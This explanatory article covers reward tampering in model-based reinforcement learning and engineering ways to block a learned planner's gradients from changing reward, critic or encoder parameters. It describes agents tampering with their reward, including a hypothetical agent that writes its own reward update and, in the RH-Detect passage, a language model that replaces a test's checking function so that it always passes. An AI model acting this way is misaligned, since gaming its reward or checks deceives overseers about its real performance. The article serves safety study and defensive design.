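# Blocking Gradients from a Learned Planner into an Agent's Reward Parameters

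## What is reward tampering, and which parts of an agent are involved?

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial agent raises its reward by interfering with whatever produces it, while doing the task that the reward stands for badly or not at all. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical score, the reward, as it can. It takes a special form in agents that plan ahead with trained neural networks, where the reward function is often a trained network too. The training that improves the planning can then also raise the score by changing the reward function. Engineers can prevent this by blocking the training signal, called the gradient, from passing from the planner into the numbers that define the reward. How much safer this makes the agent depends on what other ways it has to tamper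 with the reward.

### Agents, rewards and returns

OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the key concepts of the field, describes reinforcement learning as a loop. At each time step the agent sees something of the state of the world, chooses an action and receives a reward, a single number for how good or bad the current state is. The state is a complete description of the world at that moment; what the agent sees, its observation, may leave things out. A rule for choosing actions is a policy. Following a policy produces a trajectory of states and actions, and the sum of the rewards along it is the return:

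G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Many algorithms also discount later rewards by a factor slightly below one, so a reward now counts for more than the same reward later. With or without discounting, the agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

The reward function is the rule that turns a state into a reward, and its location matters for tampering. The usual formalism places it in the environment, outside the agent's control. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that a physical component, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, still has to compute the reward, and that an agent with a wide enough range of actions could tamper with it. In *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), the agent instead computes its own rewards by comparing its internal state with its goal. In both accounts a mechanism produces the reward, so the possibility of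 tampering depends on what can alter that mechanism.

### The parts of an agent that plans

An agent can predict the results of actions without trying them if it has a *world model*, which takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. Its *reward function*, written R(s; θ), gives the reward for a state s. The reward parameters θ are the numbers that determine which state gets which reward. There may be two of them in a toy example and perhaps millions in a neural network. A *value function* estimates the future return from a state, so the agent doesn't have to simulate the whole future. A state can have a high value even if it gives no reward now, because high-reward states usually follow it. The *planner* proposes actions. Some planners are hand-written search procedures, but a learned planner is a trained component with its own parameters, written φ.

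Dreamer is a working agent of this kind. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced its third version, which consists of three networks: a world model that predicts outcomes, a critic that estimates their value, and an actor that chooses actions. The reward predictor is part of the world model. It only forecasts the reward the environment will give, so an error in it reduces the actual reward the agent later receives. In other systems, the reward function is itself a network trained on human judgements, and there is no independent reward that would reveal a change in it.

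To score a planner, the agent lets it choose actions inside the world model for H imagined steps and adds up the rewards:

J(φ, θ) = expected value of R(ŝ₁; θ) + R(ŝ₂; θ) + … + R(ŝ_H; θ)

The hats mark states that the world model predicts. Many agents add a value estimate for the steps after H. The planner's parameters affect J through the actions, which change the predicted states, while the reward parameters affect J directly.

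Training raises J by small steps. The gradient of J is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope measures how fast J would rise if that parameter alone went up a little. A training step moves the parameters a short way uphill:

φ ← φ + α · ∂J/∂φ

Here α is the step size, a small number. Suppose the planner has a single parameter φ and its score is J = 10 − (φ − 3)². At φ = 1 the score is 6 and the slope is 4. With α = 0.1, the step takes φ to 1.4 and the score rises to 7.44. Training a real network repeats this step for many parameters at once. The software finds the slopes by backpropagation, which starts at the score and works backwards through the calculation, multiplying the slope of each operation by the slope of the next.

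In an agent that imagines its future, this backward pass can run from the reward to the predicted state, then to the action, and then to φ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a scheme, in which a trained reward network scores the imagined trajectory and the actor's gradient flows back through all of it. According to *Do Agents Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2024), a policy can be trained in imagination either by backpropagating through the reward model or by using a method such as REINFORCE. Such methods make well-rewarded actions more likely and need only the value of the reward, not a gradient through the reward model.

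### Four ways to get reward without doing the task

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reward functions. The implemented reward function is the one that runs and scores the agent, typically a program on a nearby computer. The intended reward function would reward the task the designers had in mind. Designers rely, often implicitly, on conditions under which the implemented function will match the intended one, at least eventually. An agent commits *reward function tampering* if it influences the implemented function by making some of those conditions fail. Under this definition, an agent whose good work leads its user to refine the reward has not tampered with it.

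Their example uses a real bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game by making a particular sequence of moves. Hypothetically, a capable agent could use the bug to set the score directly.

Good reward functions are hard to write by hand, so designers often train them from human feedback. An agent can then influence that feedback, which is called *feedback tampering*. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer. The agent works out how to write its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. They class feedback tampering as a form of reward function tampering because it also alters the reward function.

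*Reward-input tampering* corrupts the information that goes into the reward function but leaves the function itself unchanged. For example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving. The reward function still works as written, but it receives a false position. Some changes to the input are harmless, such as when a robot turns its head and changes what its camera shows. Everitt and colleagues therefore call a change tampering only when the agent pushes the relation between the observation and the task-relevant facts outside its intended range. Holding a picture in front of the camera does that, even though the camera still accurately records what is in front of it.

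The remaining case is *reward gaming*, in which the agent alters neither the function nor its inputs but exploits a flaw in what the function rewards. Amodei and colleagues describe an office robot that earns reward for cleaning up messes, so it makes messes to clean up. The function's inputs are accurate, but it rewards cleaning up messes rather than keeping the office clean.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that input tampering is, strictly speaking, a type of gaming. The distinction is still useful because gaming calls for a better reward function, which may not help against false inputs. Many authors call all of this reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides this broader category into flawed reward signals and training environments with too few constraints, and acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy.

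### What "wireheading" means

The word "wireheading" is associated with a 1950s experiment in which researchers put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The rats pressed the button that delivered the current and forgot to eat and sleep. Everitt and colleagues consider the experiment a real case of reward function tampering, and they note that writers sometimes use "wireheading" for an agent's tampering with the code or output of its reward function. The 2022 survey *Causal Machine Learning* uses the word only in that narrow sense.

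Other papers use "wireheading" differently. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) applies it to manipulation of the process that measures reward and ties it to the observation channel, which is closer to input tampering. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) uses it for an agent resetting its own simulated needs, and states that this is input tampering in Everitt's terms. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists wireheading and reward tampering as separate categories. A claim that a method "prevents wireheading" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which part of the reward process its author means.

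"Reward tampering" has kept a steadier meaning, including in work on language models. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, describes a model that works on a number puzzle with access to the test file and replaces the checking function with one that always passes. However, the benchmark classifies "test modification" as evaluation gaming. Under Everitt's definition, a test that determines the reward is part of the reward function, so rewriting it would be tampering.

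### The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld

Everitt and colleagues built a small puzzle in which the reward function is a physical part of the world. The agent moves around a grid and pushes objects by walking into them. The grid holds a diamond, some rocks and a goal area. The intended task is to bring diamonds, and no rocks, to the goal area. At every time step the agent receives

reward = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

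The two weights are tiles on the floor, and each flips between −1 and +1 whenever the agent stands on it. Another tile represents the user. The game starts with the wrong reward function, which favours rocks over diamonds, and visiting the user corrects it by setting the weights to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The reward function is sound as long as the agent does not bypass the user or visit the weight tiles, but nothing in the grid physically prevents it from doing either.

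An ordinary reward maximiser will tamper with its reward weights if doing so increases its total reward. In the algorithm Everitt and colleagues give for such an agent, it predicts the total future reward of each possible policy and picks the policy with the largest total. Each reward depends on the weights in force when it arrives, so a policy that changes the weights early is credited with all the rewards that follow under the new weights. The best such policy sets both weights to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. This takes one step on the diamond tile if the agent avoids the user, or one step on the rock tile if it has passed the user. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, the agent then receives a reward of 2 per time step, whereas the intended weights would have given 0.

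An agent has nothing to gain from changing its reward function if that function already gives the maximum reward in every state. In the example, only someone who knows which tiles count as the reward function and what the designers expected can recognize the tampering. The planning algorithm treats those tiles like any others, and moves the agent onto them because doing so increases its reward.

*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes an earlier version based on the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, where the player can change the rules by pushing the words that state them. At first the agent is rewarded for gathering diamonds, but rocks are more plentiful, so it can get the most reward by pushing the reward word and then gathering rocks. In the experiments, a standard learning agent quickly learned to do this. It collected more reward than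 an agent that judged its plans by the current reward function, but did much worse at gathering diamonds, so comparing the two by reward alone would have favored the wrong agent.

Trained agents can fail at a task that an optimal agent would solve. Metoyer rewarded agents for finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal, and also for relieving three simulated needs. One extra action reset all the needs to zero. The reward for relief could never exceed 0.75 in an episode, and on every layout Metoyer sampled, some way of solving the task earned more than that. An optimal agent would press the reset once or twice and still solve the task. The trained agents solved it in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without the reset action. When Metoyer subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each press, agents solved the task in every run of the setting where Metoyer tried this. The gridworld shows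 which behavior the reward makes optimal, but that is not enough to predict what a learning algorithm will do when tampering is available and carries little penalty.

### Inside the computation and outside it

In the gridworld, the agent changes θ by walking to a tile. In a model-based agent with a trained reward function, training can also change θ, without the agent moving or any tile flipping. In the same reward formula, the slope of the reward with respect to θ_rock is the number of rocks in the goal area. If the planner simulates a future with one rock there, the slope is 1, and a training step that adjusts θ along with φ will increase the rock weight.

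A planner can thus affect the reward parameters θ through gradients inside the computation or through actions in the world. Gradients can change θ only where the training signal reaches it and the training step is free to update it. The designers wrote that computation and can cut the connection, for instance with a stop-gradient, an operation that passes a number forward and sends no training signal back. The planner can still act through the tile, the game bug or the manufacturer's update server, and no edit to the backward pass removes those. Amodei and colleagues wanted a broader remedy, a way to "route the optimization pressure of powerful algorithms around parts of their environment". A stop-gradient does this for one part of the agent's own program. The agent can still step on the weight tile, and whether it has a reason to do so depends on which reward function it uses to judge the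 future.

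## How can a planner's gradient change the reward, and how is it blocked?

Training can raise the planning score J(φ, θ) by changing the planner's parameters φ, which changes the plan, or the reward parameters θ, which changes how many points the same plan earns. By default, automatic differentiation software computes a gradient for every trainable parameter used to calculate the score, including θ. If the optimiser then uses these gradients to update all the parameters, the reward function shifts towards rewarding whatever the planner already does.

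### Two derivatives of one score

Leaving randomness aside, the imagined future unfolds one step at a time. The planner π picks an action from the predicted state, and the world model f returns the next state:

a_t = π(ŝ_t; φ)

ŝ_{t+1} = f(ŝ_t, a_t)

The score J adds up the rewards R(ŝ_t; θ) of the H predicted states, so its slope in the planner's parameters is

∂J/∂φ = Σ_t (∂R/∂ŝ_t) · (dŝ_t/dφ)

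Each term multiplies the reward's response to a change in the predicted state by the state's response to a change in the planner. That second factor builds up along the trajectory, because a change in φ alters an action, which alters the next state, which alters the actions after it. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2025), in *First Order Model-Based RL through Decoupled Backpropagation*, write out the recursion for a method that trains walking robots:

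dŝ_{t+1}/dφ = (∂f/∂ŝ_t) · (dŝ_t/dφ) + (∂f/∂a_t) · (da_t/dφ)

Their reward also depends directly on the action, which adds one more term to the sum.

The slope in the reward parameters is much simpler:

∂J/∂θ = Σ_t ∂R(ŝ_t; θ)/∂θ

The formula for ∂J/∂θ contains no derivative of the planner or the world model. It holds the predicted states fixed and measures how their total reward changes as the reward weights change slightly. A step θ ← θ + α · ∂J/∂θ leaves the predicted states unchanged and, if it is small, raises J by about α times the squared length of the gradient. This gain is positive whenever the gradient isn't zero, even if the plan is bad.

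### Inflating the score of a fixed plan

In the gridworld, let the reward be θ₁ for each diamond delivered and θ₂ for each rock, with intended weights θ = (1, −1). The plan delivers 2 diamonds and 1 rock, so J = 2 − 1 = 1. The gradient of J with respect to θ is (2, 1), the numbers of diamonds and rocks delivered. With a step size of 0.5, each step adds 1 to the diamond weight and 0.5 to the rock weight.

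| Steps taken on θ | Diamond weight | Rock weight | Score of the plan | Score if the agent left the rock behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 8 |

After three steps, the score has risen from 1 to 8.5, but the agent still delivers 2 diamonds and 1 rock, which the intended weights still value at 1. The last column shows the more serious damage. Leaving the rock behind would have raised the score at the start, but by the third step it would lower the score by half a point. From then on, ordinary training of φ will teach the planner to fetch rocks.

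If the planner had learned to leave the rock behind before θ changed, the gradient would have been (2, 0) and the rock weight would have stayed at −1. The leaked gradient raises the weight of whatever the plan contains at the time, including mistakes, and plans contain the most mistakes early in training.

A reward network usually has a bias, a constant that it adds to every output. The slope of J with respect to this bias is H, the number of imagined steps, so with 15 steps and a step size of 0.5, one update adds 7.5 to the reward of every state. This inflation is harmless when all plans have the same length, because their ranking doesn't change, but a higher bias favours longer plans if some can end early.

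A rise in the score is therefore hard to interpret when θ could have moved. Writing φ′ and θ′ for the parameters after training, the rise splits into two parts:

J(φ′, θ′) − J(φ, θ) = [J(φ′, θ) − J(φ, θ)] + [J(φ′, θ′) − J(φ′, θ)]

The first bracket compares the new plan with the old one under the old reward weights, and the second is the effect of changing those weights. In the example, the first is 0 and the second is 7.5. Anyone who keeps a copy of the old weights can calculate both.

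Continued training on human labels stops the reward weights from drifting without limit, but leaves a steady bias in favour of the current plan. Suppose the labels pull θ back towards the right values θ* with strength k, so that the total push on θ is g − k(θ − θ*), where g is the planner's gradient. The weights then settle at θ* + g/k. With g = (2, 1) and k = 1, that is (3, 0), and the agent is indifferent to rocks. With k = 10, it is (1.2, −0.9), an error small enough that it could be mistaken for noise.

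### The same error in critics

The closest published derivation concerns the critic, the network that estimates future return. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) examines agents in which an actor and a critic share an encoder, which condenses raw observations into a compact internal description. The actor's loss is minus the critic's estimate for the actor's chosen action, and each training step minimises the sum of the actor's and critic's losses. Compared with using separate encoders, this adds two gradient terms. One changes the critic's weights in the direction that raises its estimate, which is ∂J/∂θ again with a critic in place of the reward. The other changes the encoder's weights to the same effect. Shared encoders had proved unstable in an earlier code base, which therefore gave each network its own. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* attributes the instability mainly to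 this bias in the actor's loss.

A critic's gradient can also change the critic's own training target. *Higher-order derivatives*, a guide to JAX, a software library for differentiating programs, gives an example. A critic with weights (0.1, −0.1, 0) is trained on a move from state (1, 2, −1) to state (2, 1, 0) with a reward of 1. Its estimates are −0.1 for the first state and 0.1 for the second, so the target for the first state is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 and the error is 1.2. The correct update multiplies the error by the first state, giving (1.2, 2.4, −1.2). Naive code gives (−1.2, 1.2, −1.2), which moves the first weight in the wrong direction, because the target depends on the same weights and the gradient also moves the target towards the estimate. Treating the target as a constant gives the correct update.

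Some designs fail without this separation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first proposal to improve a controller by sending gradients back through a learned model of the world. One version adds a curiosity reward proportional to the model's prediction error. The model is trained to reduce that error, while the controller is trained to seek out states where it is large. If the controller's gradient also updated the model's parameters, the model would learn to predict badly, because larger errors increase the controller's reward.

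### Four ways to block the gradient

A *stop-gradient* works inside the formula for the score. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) defines the operator sg so that sg(x) = x when the program computes the score, and the gradient of sg(x) is 0 when it works backwards to compute gradients.

```
states = imagine(world_model, φ)
score  = sum of R(s; stop_gradient(θ)) over states
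step every parameter along the gradient of the score
# θ's share of that gradient is exactly zero
```

The stop-gradient guarantees only that the expression containing it sends no gradient to θ, for as long as that expression stays in the code. This holds even if a single optimiser handles all the parameters. If someone later adds a second term to the planner's objective and calls the reward network without a stop-gradient, the planner's gradient will reach θ again. A separate loss on human labels can still train θ, which is usually what the designers want, although the agent's actions may influence which labels it gets.

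*Separate optimisers* let the software compute the unwanted gradient and then decline to use it.

```
planner_optimiser holds φ;  reward_optimiser holds θ

compute gradients of (−score)
planner_optimiser.step()
clear all gradients              # easy to forget

compute gradients of the error on human labels
reward_optimiser.step()
clear all gradients
```

The guarantee here is weaker because it depends on the code clearing old gradients at every step. PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library, adds new gradients to the stored ones until they are cleared. Without the marked line, the planner's gradient for θ stays in memory, and the reward optimiser applies it together with the labels' gradient. Some recipes also don't use separate optimisers. The one in PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell* updates the world model, actor and critic jointly, so the separation has to come from the losses.

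*Freezing* removes θ from training.

```
mark θ as not trainable
repeat: train φ on the score
mark θ as trainable again        # only if the reward is to learn later
```

PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* explains that frozen parameters are left out of the backward calculation, so they receive no gradient from any loss in the program until they are unfrozen. The freeze can be very brief. The Dreamer losses in PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.objectives.dreamer* freeze the world model's parameters only while generating the actor's imagined trajectory. A user in the forum thread *Neat way of temporarily disabling grads for a model?* asks about doing the same by hand, with a loop that freezes a critic's parameters before the policy's loss is computed and unfreezes them afterward. A brief freeze works because PyTorch determines what to record during the forward calculation.

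Freezing a reward model also preserves its errors. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) proposes a method that screens each new piece of experience before the agent learns from it, and compares it with a simpler agent that skips the screening and uses a reward model frozen after an initial training period. The comparison needed a frozen model because one that kept learning would have fitted the unintended bonus that the agent was exploiting. The frozen model was enough by itself when the initial data had taught it the true reward. In an environment called Absent Supervisor, the initial data had not done so, and the agent without screening learned to hack the reward and its performance collapsed.

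A *snapshot* allows the reward to learn while the planner trains against a copy.

```
repeat:
    θ_fixed ← a copy of θ        # belongs to no optimiser
    K times:
        score = sum of R(s; θ_fixed) over imagined states
        step φ along the gradient of the score
    train θ on new human labels
```

The reward snapshot stays fixed for K planner steps, so any rise in the score over that stretch comes from the plan. The next copy updates the snapshot to the current θ. This copy must duplicate the weights, because a plain assignment in Python only creates a second name for them, and the snapshot then changes whenever θ does.

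Some agents update the slow copy gradually. PyTorch's guide does this for the critic, with the rule θ_slow ← (1 − τ) · θ_slow + τ · θ and an example value of τ = 0.02. At that rate, the slow copy takes about 34 updates to absorb half of a sudden change. Slow copying steadies training, but it only delays bad changes and doesn't block them.

### Why the block sits on the parameters

A stop-gradient can go in several places around a reward network, and the placements have very different effects.

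| Expression in the score | Does the planner φ get a gradient? | Do the reward parameters θ get a gradient? |
|---|---|---|
| R(ŝ; θ) | yes | yes |
| R(ŝ; sg(θ)) | yes | no |
| R(sg(ŝ); θ) | no | yes |
| sg(R(ŝ; θ)) | no | no |

Only R(ŝ; sg(θ)) keeps the gradient out of the reward parameters θ while still letting the planner learn. A planner that learns by backpropagation needs ∂R/∂ŝ, the reward's response to a change in the predicted state, because every term of ∂J/∂φ contains that factor. A stop on the reward's input sets the factor to zero. In the worked example, the planner would no longer get any signal that dropping the rock helps, and the reward weights would still inflate. A stop around the whole reward protects θ but also ends the planner's learning.

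OpenAI's *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, a tutorial on an algorithm that trains a policy against a learned critic, describes gradient ascent "with respect to policy parameters only", with the critic's parameters treated as constants. Gradients still flow through the critic to the action, because the policy learns from them. In PyTorch, setting the reward network's parameters to "not trainable" preserves the gradient to its inputs. Wrapping the call in a block that disables all gradients removes that gradient too, an easy mistake because the block looks like a tidier way to do the same thing.

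Even if the reward's input is open to gradients, the reward must have a useful slope. A reward of 1 when the diamond is in the goal area and 0 elsewhere is flat almost everywhere, so ∂R/∂ŝ is zero there and the planner learns nothing from it. Amigo and colleagues chose their simulator partly because its designers had written its reward functions for gradient-based methods.

A planner trained with REINFORCE uses only the reward's value, so sg(R(ŝ; θ)) doesn't remove any gradient it needs. PyTorch's guide includes this option, with the stop placed on the advantage, the amount by which an action's return exceeds the critic's estimate. Without the stop, the planner's gradient would reach θ and push the predicted reward down. This is because the loss is minus the advantage times the logarithm of the action's probability, and that logarithm is never positive for discrete actions, so minimising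 the loss through θ lowers the advantage.

*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* describes the other exception, a planner that cuts gradients at the world model's state inputs. It solves for the future states as well as the actions, and penalises each one-step prediction for its distance from the goal. In the linear case the prediction is A · sg(s_t) + B · a_t. The stop-gradient, sg, blocks the path back through earlier states, but the action keeps its gradient because it enters the prediction directly. A designer can therefore cut some of the gradient paths from action to score, provided that at least one remains.

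### Leaks through a shared encoder

So far θ has stood for everything that determines the reward. In a real network, the reward function is often a small set of final layers, called a head, on top of an encoder whose output the planner also uses. If only the head's weights are blocked, the planner's gradient can still change the reward by changing the encoder.

In the worked example, freezing the reward weights at (1, −1) achieves little while the gradient still reaches the encoder. Suppose the encoder reports the number of diamonds multiplied by c₁ and the number of rocks multiplied by c₂, with c = (1, 1) at first. The same plan then scores J = 2c₁ − c₂ = 1, and the gradient in c is (2, −1). Three steps of size 0.5 take c to (4, −0.5) and raise the score to 3.5, 6 and then 8.5, as before. The effective reward for a diamond and a rock is again 4 and 0.5, but a check on the frozen weights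 would not detect the change.

Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, found this leak when training agents to control simulated bodies from camera images. Their actor and critic shared an image encoder, and training was unstable. One of the two causes they found was that updating the encoder with the actor's loss also changed the critic inside that loss. Blocking the actor's gradient from the encoder improved results considerably. In the final design, only the critic's optimiser and an image-reconstruction loss may change the shared layers. The encoder held over 90% of the agent's parameters, so blocking the gradient only in the layers above it would have protected less than 10% of them. The encoder learned more slowly with the block in place, so they compensated by updating the encoder faster than the other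 layers in the slowly updated copy of the critic.

How much of the gradient to block depends on the purpose. The remedy in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* freezes the critic's weights and the encoder where the critic evaluates an action, but lets the actor's gradient reach the encoder through the choice of action. Other researchers block that second path too. The difference in performance was negligible in preliminary experiments on simulated control tasks, so blocking only the first path seems to be enough for stable training. However, the critic doesn't stay fixed, because the actor's gradient still changes the encoder that the critic uses at the next step. This change is a side effect of improving the actor rather than a direct push towards higher estimates, but a designer who needs the reward function to stay exactly the same has to block both paths or give the reward its own encoder.

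Dreamer 4, an agent whose policy and reward heads read one large network, keeps that network frozen while the policy trains in imagination. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that training the whole network gives small additional benefits, but the prediction and reward losses must then continue alongside to preserve the network's ability to predict and to estimate reward. The reward loss acts as the pull of strength k in the earlier calculation, which keeps the reward near its proper values but cannot hold it exactly there.

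A gradient can also reach the encoder through the first state of an imagined trajectory. Imagination usually starts from an encoded real observation, and unless the code detaches that state, the backward pass continues through the imagined trajectory into the encoder. The code posted in the forum thread *Neat way of temporarily disabling grads for a model?* omitted this step, though the poster later noted that the real program detached the states. Losses other than the planner's can also send gradients into the encoder. PyTorch's guide describes an additional critic loss on real experience. If its inputs stay attached, this loss also trains the internal description that the reward predictor takes as input.

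### Leaks without a gradient

Many networks normalise their internal signals by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running measure of spread. The network updates these statistics whenever it processes data in training mode. These updates don't use gradients, so neither a stop-gradient nor marking the parameters as not trainable prevents them.

Suppose the reward network outputs the number of diamonds, normalised with a running average of 1 and a spread of 1. A state with 2 diamonds gets a reward of 1. As the planner improves, its imagined states come to hold 3 diamonds on average, the running average rises to 3, and the same state now gets −1. The planner has changed the reward function, even though this drift doesn't tend to raise the planner's reward and in this case lowers it.

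Putting the reward network in evaluation mode keeps the statistics from changing. In the forum thread *Correct way to freeze a part of a model*, a user points out that switching a large model to training mode also switches every part inside it, including the part meant to stay frozen. The code has to restore evaluation mode for that part each time this happens.

### A world model trained to please the planner

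The score depends on the world model too, because the world model supplies the states that the reward function sees. If ω stands for the world model's parameters, then

∂J/∂ω = Σ_t (∂R/∂ŝ_t) · (dŝ_t/dω)

Blocking θ doesn't affect the gradient into the world model, and following that gradient makes the predictions more optimistic. In the example, suppose the world model has one parameter m, the number of diamonds it expects the plan to deliver, correctly set at 2. The score is m − 1, so its slope in m is 1, and three steps of size 0.5 raise the prediction to 3.5 diamonds and the score to 2.5. The reward function and its weights are unchanged, but the function is now scoring a delivery that won't happen. Unlike an inflated reward weight, this error shows up when the agent carries out the plan and counts 2 diamonds.

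The standard remedy is to train the world model only on how well it predicts. *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning* (2018) trains its dynamics module on trajectories, without using tasks or rewards. The dynamics and reward modules are connected only through a shared representation, with stop-gradients between parts of the network. They were separated so that one could be reused when the other changed.

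Training the world model and reward model separately can make reward predictions less accurate. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) studies world models that cannot represent their environment perfectly. It measures "hallucinated" reward error, the reward model's error on states that the world model has predicted, and argues that the reward model should be fitted to the particular world model in use. Adjusting both together could reduce the error further, since a less accurate world model sometimes gives better reward predictions. The paper nonetheless suggests training the world model on its own objective first and the reward model second, which removes the circular dependence between them but may miss the best pair. As a compromise, some researchers fit the world model so that the planner's gradient inside it matches the gradient in the real environment. Planning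 then influences what the world model learns, but the model's predictions are still checked against real data.

### Testing for a leak

This kind of leak produces no error message and makes the training curve look better. It can be detected by comparing the reward function before and after a single planner update.

```
probe   ← a fixed set of raw observations
θ_old   ← a copy of θ
r_old   ← reward outputs on probe

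compute gradients of (−score)
check: gradient for θ is absent or exactly zero
check: gradient for φ is not zero
apply the planner update

check: θ equals θ_old exactly
check: reward outputs on probe equal r_old
```

The gradient check detects a missing stop-gradient, and the check on φ detects one in the wrong place. Weights can still change when their gradient is zero, because many optimisers apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, or momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next. In the forum thread *Detached weights still being updated*, a user found detached weights changing, and people who replied traced this to weight decay. With momentum of 0.9, one leaked step of (1, 0.5) in the worked example would move the weights by a further (0.9, 0.45) on the next update, even after the leak had been fixed. PyTorch skips a parameter if its stored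 gradient is deleted rather than set to zero. Comparing θ with its earlier copy detects changes from either weight decay or momentum.

Neither of those checks would detect a shared encoder or a drifting running average. Comparing outputs would, provided the probe consists of raw observations. If it consists of encoded states saved earlier, the test bypasses the encoder and passes when it should fail. Evaluation mode keeps deliberate randomness out of the comparison, but if the reward network runs in training mode during planning, its output for one state depends on the other states in the batch, so the test should cover that mode too. According to PyTorch's guide, even the warm-up run that prepares a model for faster execution may modify running statistics.

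For the world model, the matching test compares the predicted trajectory before and after the planner update, using the same starting observation and actions. Any finite set of test inputs can miss the states where something changed, so it should include recent states from the planner's imagined futures, where the gradient has the strongest effect. It is also worth running the test once with the block removed, to confirm that it fails.

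## Which working systems already block such gradients?

Published agents have blocked gradients of this kind since at least 2017. Their designers mostly wanted stable training or useful goals, not protection against tampering, and few reported results for the same agent without the block. Other designs deliberately send the planner's gradient into the reward function. They work because the final loss is computed from real returns or expert actions, which a change in the reward parameters cannot rewrite.

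### Rewards made from prediction errors

A curiosity reward based on prediction error, like the one in Schmidhuber's design, helps in games where the ordinary reward is rare, but it makes the agent's own prediction network part of its reward function. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, built a curious agent for the video games VizDoom and Super Mario Bros. An encoder turns each screen image into a list of features. A forward model predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and its error sets the reward:

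reward = (η/2) · ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

A third network, the inverse model, predicts the agent's action from the features before and after a step. Training it leads the encoder to keep what the agent can affect and to drop things like leaves moving in the wind.

The paper combines all of this training in a single objective, which raises the reward and lowers the two networks' prediction losses. Taken literally, that objective contains the forward model's error twice, with opposite signs. The forward loss L is half the squared error, so the reward is ηL, and for a single step the two terms add up to

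βL − ληL = (β − λη) · L

Here β is the weight of the forward loss and λ is the weight of the policy's reward. Pathak and colleagues used β = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, so the sum is negative for any η above 2, and training would make the forward model predict badly. They therefore keep the policy's loss out of the forward model to prevent the "degenerate solution of agent rewarding itself". Blocking the gradient doesn't hinder the policy's learning, because the policy learns by a relative of REINFORCE, which doesn't need a gradient through the reward.

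None of the baselines removes the gradient block, so only reasoning supports the warning. The experiments do show that the content of the reward matters. In a VizDoom maze with the goal 270 steps away, the curious agent learned to reach the goal every time, while the same learner without curiosity never did. When Pathak and colleagues replaced the curiosity reward with random noise, no agent reached the goal.

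The encoder also helps define the reward, and the forward model's loss trains it to produce predictable features. An encoder that gave every image the same features would make prediction perfect and the reward zero. The inverse model prevents this, because identical features contain no information about which action the agent took.

The agent can still seek out unpredictable things through its actions. White noise on a screen can't be predicted, so an agent rewarded for raw prediction error may stand in front of it forever. The learned features solve this problem when the agent can't control the noise. The curious agent still got a perfect score with white noise covering 40% of its view. But Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, acknowledge that the method fails when the agent itself causes the noise. For example, an agent holding a television's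 remote control can reward itself by pressing buttons, even though the gradient is blocked.

An alternative method trains five forward models and rewards the agent for actions whose outcomes the models predict differently. Given enough examples of random noise, all five learn to predict its average, so their predictions converge and the reward fades. The difference between predictions depends only on the current state and the proposed action, not on what happens next, so its gradient can train the policy directly.

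The position of the block matters here because the policy's gradient now passes through the forward models. Suppose two models predict 2 and 4 for some action, which gives a variance of 1. If the policy's gradient could also update the models, one step of size 0.5 would move their predictions to 1.5 and 4.5 and raise the variance to 2.25, with no change in the action. The method avoids this by alternating between training the forward models with the policy frozen and training the policy with the models frozen.

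Another way to deal with noise is to give the agent a prediction problem that always has a definite answer. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) uses a *target network* whose weights are random and never change. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's output on the images the agent has seen. The agent's bonus reward is the predictor's error, which tends to be large for unfamiliar images. With this bonus, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare rewards.

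Only the target half of this reward function is frozen. The predictor has to keep learning, or familiar places would stay rewarding. Burda and colleagues consider the objection that a powerful enough optimiser could make the predictor copy the target exactly, which would leave no reward anywhere. To test this, they trained the predictor on images of many handwritten zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell only as the number of examples grew, so ordinary gradient training didn't find the perfect copy, at least in this small test.

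The frozen target's weights cannot adapt to the scale of the images, so Burda and colleagues normalise each input with running statistics. They also divide the reward by a running estimate of how much the curiosity returns vary. Both steps open the gradient-free leak described earlier, even though the target's weights never change.

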